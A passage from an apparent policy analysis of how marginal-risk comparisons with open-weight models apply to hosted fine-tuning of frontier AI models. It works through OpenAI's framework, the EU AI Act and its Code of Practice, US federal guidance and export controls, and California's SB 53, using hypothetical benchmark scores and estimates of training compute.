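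The marginal-risk clause would give different results for the three classified models. ChatGPT agent is about 17 months old. If open-weight models trail in biology by the four to eight months that AISI gives for general ability, they caught up with ChatGPT agent between November 2025 and March 2026. Letting customers fine-tune a model of that level would then add little for someone able to run an open-weight one. The model would still be classified as High and need the corresponding safeguards, because OpenAI measures it against the tools of 2021. To relax those safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that another model had reached High capability in biology, and there is too little public evidence to do that.

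The evidence is better for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks, and GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits, so a developer could reasonably argue that an open-weight model meets the second criterion. The developer could also easily show that these models have weaker protections, since their weights are public.

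The developer would still have to show that fine-tuning access adds no meaningful risk. A hosted service would spare customers the hardware and skill that the GLM models require. Specialist training might also make GPT-5.3-Codex more capable than the same training could make GLM-5.3, and only fine-tuning and testing both models would show whether it does.

OpenAI could not use the clause for GPT-6 Astra on present evidence, because no open-weight model is known to have reached Critical capability. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one could match Astra in March or April 2027. OpenAI could then argue that fine-tuning access to Astra adds little risk, even though the total risk from cyberattacks would probably be higher than it is now.

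## How governments use the comparison

A government that puts the comparison with other models into law has to specify what creates a duty and what ends it, while a developer following its own framework can decide how much weight to give the comparison. The European Union has put the comparison into law in several places. In the United States, federal agencies have used marginal risk mainly in advice, while state laws rely on fixed amounts of computing power.

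### What triggers a duty

Some rules have an absolute trigger, which depends only on properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test or the computing power used to train it. A marginal trigger depends on how far the model exceeds what people can already get.

In the invented example from earlier, the fine-tuned frontier model scores 80 and the best fine-tuned open-weight model scores 60. Suppose three countries each require providers to vet their fine-tuning customers, but under different conditions. Then someone releases a new open-weight model that scores 75 after fine-tuning.

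| Vetting is compulsory if | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model scores above 70 | Yes (80) | Yes (80) |
| It leads the best open-weight model by more than 10 points | Yes (20) | No (5) |
| Its training used more than a set amount of computing power | Yes | Yes |

The marginal rule spares honest customers a check that now reduces a well-equipped attacker's gain by only five points. However, it also ends the check for people who would never have run an open-weight model and who may gain far more than five points from the service. The duty to check customers would return as soon as a new frontier model scored 90, so providers' obligations would change with other companies' releases. Regulators would also have to fine-tune and test every leading open-weight model to know whether the duty applied.

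A marginal trigger also creates a bad incentive. A provider could end its own duty by publishing an open-weight model that scores 75, which would raise the total risk.

Absolute rules avoid these problems, but they can remain a burden long after they stop protecting anyone. A compute trigger is the easiest to apply, because developers know before training starts roughly how much compute they will use. It is also the least closely tied to what a model can do in a dangerous field.

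### Comparisons in European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's guidelines for these companies (2025), a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to meet this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform.

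The class is therefore partly relative, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time. A provider can argue that its model falls short of that level, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on its safeguards to make the case. A strong open-weight release does not help the provider much, because the legal comparison is with the most advanced models. A frontier model stays in the class even if an open-weight model catches up with it.

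Providers can show that they meet the extra duties by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares, 2026).

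Commitment 6 of the Code contains the clearest marginal-risk rule. It requires signatories to protect their models' weights from theft and leaks, but exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can download. Google DeepMind's security clause uses similar reasoning.

The exemption covers only security. Commitment 5, which deals with safeguards against misuse, has no equivalent exemption. A provider might be exempt from securing the weights of an old model that reaches 55 when the open-weight alternative reaches 60. If it offers fine-tuning on that model, it would still have to keep the risk from its customers at an acceptable level, even though the marginal uplift is zero.

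Commitment 6 also leaves unclear whether a model must be inferior in every dangerous field or only overall. A model could trail on general tests while leading in biology. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading. Under the Code's glossary, such comparisons are between single versions of models, so a published fine-tuned version of an open-weight model could presumably serve as the baseline.

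### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Under the Code's second comparison, a signatory can skip some of the work on a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

A reference model must have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or its provider must have completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

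The new model then has to pass three tests for each type of risk:

1. The signatory does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that does not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, in their safeguards for example, is likely to raise the risk materially.

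If a model passes, the signatory does not have to let independent outside evaluators test it before release or give them access to it afterwards. The signatory also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory does not have to update that report every six months either. It must still run benchmarks, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents.

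This comparison is with a model whose risks somebody has accepted, whereas a marginal-risk argument compares a new model with the most dangerous thing already available. A competitor could not use GLM-5.3 for this comparison, for instance, unless Z.ai had put the model through the full assessment and reported it to the AI Office. Open-weight models that were already on the market in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment if nothing else suggests that their risks are unacceptable.

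The provision may also limit the gradual build-up of risk across successive models. A model that has skipped outside evaluation has arguably not completed the full assessment, so it could not serve as the reference for the next model. If two successive models each add 5% to the risk, the signatory would have to compare the second with the original reference and account for an increase of just over 10%. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

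### A fine-tuning service under the Code

The Code has no separate rules for hosted fine-tuning, but several of its general rules apply. Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider releases the model. Evaluators must be at least as good at getting dangerous performance out of a model as the malicious users they are worried about, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the methods for doing this. A provider that opened its best model to fine-tuning could not rely only on tests of the safeguarded version.

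A provider may assess a model on the assumption that customers will only prompt it, then later let them fine-tune it, which changes what they can do with the model. When a provider deliberately makes a material change of this kind, the Code requires a full new assessment and an updated report before the change reaches the market. The model could also lose its "similarly safe" status.

The assessment has to show that the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not set a baseline for this. It says the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, without specifying what the barriers were before. It does suggest that signatories study what other models on the market can do. In the invented example, the fine-tuned frontier model adds 60 points over internet search but only 20 over the open-weight alternative,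 so a provider and the AI Office could disagree about whether "significantly" applies even with the same scores.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The AI Act does not settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes another company's model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines under which a customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

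A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold for a modification would be a third of that, or 10²⁵. A customer who fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens would use about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0002% of the original training compute. Crossing the threshold would take almost 17 trillion tokens.

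Customers often cannot find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model. If that model has systemic risk, the Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, reaching this threshold would still take 5.6 trillion tokens, more than 50,000 times the data in the customer's file.

Real figures from earlier give a similar result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, so the one-third threshold is 700,000 hours. If chip-hours are a fair substitute for operations and cost $2 each, crossing the threshold would cost $1.4 million. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a budget of at least a million dollars, might just be able to afford that. Microsoft pauses a job when it reaches $5,000, which would pay for 2,500 hours, less than 0.4% of the threshold.

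If an honest business crosses the threshold, its documentation need only cover the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the business must notify the European Commission and take on the safety duties of a frontier developer. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes this as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to fall well below the threshold.

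One objection is that compute is a poor measure of what fine-tuning does. Removing a model's refusals can greatly change the risk with little training. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports that institutions have materially changed what open-weight models can do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. An alternative would be to test each modified model's capabilities against the original's, but regulators would have to decide how large a difference makes a new model, and somebody would have to pay for the tests.

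The Commission divides responsibility on the reasoning that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a very large modification. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should cover them in its own risk assessment. The Commission adds in its FAQ that the guidelines are not legally binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

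For hosted services, a footnote in the guidelines may matter more than the one-third rule. It suggests that when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface, control of the weights may help determine which of them counts as the modifier. The provider normally keeps the weights. If the Commission therefore regards the provider as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is a later stage of the provider's own model, and the provider is responsible for it. A customer who can download the fine-tuned weights, as Tinker allows, is more likely to count as the modifier.

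### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

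The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. The Commission has not named the recipients. "Similarly safe" status excuses providers from independent evaluation, among other things, so a provider that relies on this status should expect to have to justify it.

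The AI Office has so far preferred technical discussions with companies to formal measures, and expects these to intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years. She wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

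Several models that customers can still fine-tune are not yet subject to full enforcement. Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku both qualify for this later deadline, though OpenAI will have retired GPT-4.1 by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the service most likely to add uplift, does not qualify.

### Federal policy in the United States

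In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models. The agency relied heavily on marginal risk, assessing the risks and benefits these models add beyond those of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect evidence and be ready to act if the risk grew.

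That advice was based on the models available at the time, long before an open-weight model could complete a simulated attack on a company network. The NTIA's method remains more useful than its finding, because the agency asked the government to keep repeating the comparison as models improved.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department body, included the same idea in its draft guidance on managing misuse risk. The January 2025 revision encouraged developers to assess how much a model adds to what malicious users could already do, and it gave more attention to open-weight models. A provider could use the guidance to decide how to test a fine-tuning service, but it is voluntary and doesn't require providers to offer or withhold one.

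The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two closed ones. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide.

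Fable was evidently available again later in the summer, because Hugging Face ran into the model's guardrails while investigating the attack on its servers. But the directive shows that the federal government is willing to treat access to a hosted model as an export. A fine-tuning service on a frontier model would give customers more access than the directive restricted, so it could face the same treatment.

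### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. A model that its developer pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then trained further with 3 × 10²⁵ would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

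SB 53 places its duties on the "frontier developer", the person who used or intends to use that much computing power. A customer who fine-tunes a covered model with a tiny fraction of that amount does not seem to qualify. The original developer keeps its duties, and the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for modification, as a fine-tuning service does. The law does not directly assign responsibility for harm done with a customer's version.

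A customer could thus become a provider in Europe without becoming a frontier developer in California. In the hypothetical example above, a modification that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would pass the European threshold but reach only 12% of the Californian one.

SB 53 also contains a small marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not an open-weight model. This is the pre-AI baseline described earlier, so a strong open-weight release would not change a fine-tuning service's duties in California.

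New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act largely follows California's definitions, so it should treat fine-tuning in much the same way.

### The dispute over open weights

None of these laws prohibits open-weight models. In the July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies asked policymakers not to ban them. CBS News reports that they conceded open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that a ban was the wrong response. They thought open models would help people find and repair vulnerabilities.

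Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Amodei's objection about safeguards is narrower than a call for a ban. Security researcher Justin Cappos of New York University told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Both sides can be right, since a model that helps defenders find flaws can also help an attacker who has removed its refusals. The dispute is about which effect is larger, and the letter shows only that defenders benefit.

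Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.

The case for export controls is strongest before a model's weights are published. A government can stop a company from sending unpublished weights abroad, and it can restrict the sale of chips that foreign developers need. It could also limit foreign access to hosted frontier models, which might slow the development of open-weight models because ordinary outputs from frontier models can help to train them.

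The case against such controls is that they can restrict little. American export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has already published. The leading open-weight models are also Chinese, so a ban on publication by American companies would leave them available. Controls on hosted access can also hurt people they are not aimed at, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, much as Commitment 6 does. The department withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

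### What a restriction would do to the baseline

Successfully restricting new open-weight releases would make fine-tuning access matter more. Suppose that next year the fine-tuned frontier model scores 90 and its safeguarded version refuses the task. The best fine-tuned open-weight model scores 75 if new releases continue, but stays at 60 if they stop today.

| | Malicious user's score with access to frontier fine-tuning | Score without access | Marginal uplift from access |
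|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight releases continue | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Open-weight releases stop | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The marginal uplift doubles even though the fine-tuning service is the same in both rows. Stopping open-weight releases lowers the score by 15 points for users who can't get past the provider's checks, but has no effect on the score for those who can, because the frontier service is better than the open-weight models. Each restriction is therefore most effective when the other is also in place, so a government that limited open weights would have a stronger reason to regulate fine-tuning services.

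The baseline would stop rising after a worldwide halt, but it would not fall, because people would keep the models they had. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026, with the frontier gaining 14 points a year. If open-weight models stopped improving and the frontier kept that pace, the gap would reach 22 points within a year. People could still improve existing models by fine-tuning them, so the true gap might be smaller.

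A halt would also weaken the clauses that rely on marginal risk. Each new frontier model would be further ahead of the best open-weight model, so fewer closed models would qualify for the exemption in Commitment 6. OpenAI could rarely cite an open-weight competitor as a reason to relax its safeguards.

A ban that covered only American developers would change much less, because the baseline would still be a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Controls on foreign access to hosted models would divide users by nationality. In the first row of the table, an attacker abroad who could not evade the controls would have only the open-weight model and a score of 75, while one in the United States could still try to reach 90 through the fine-tuning service.
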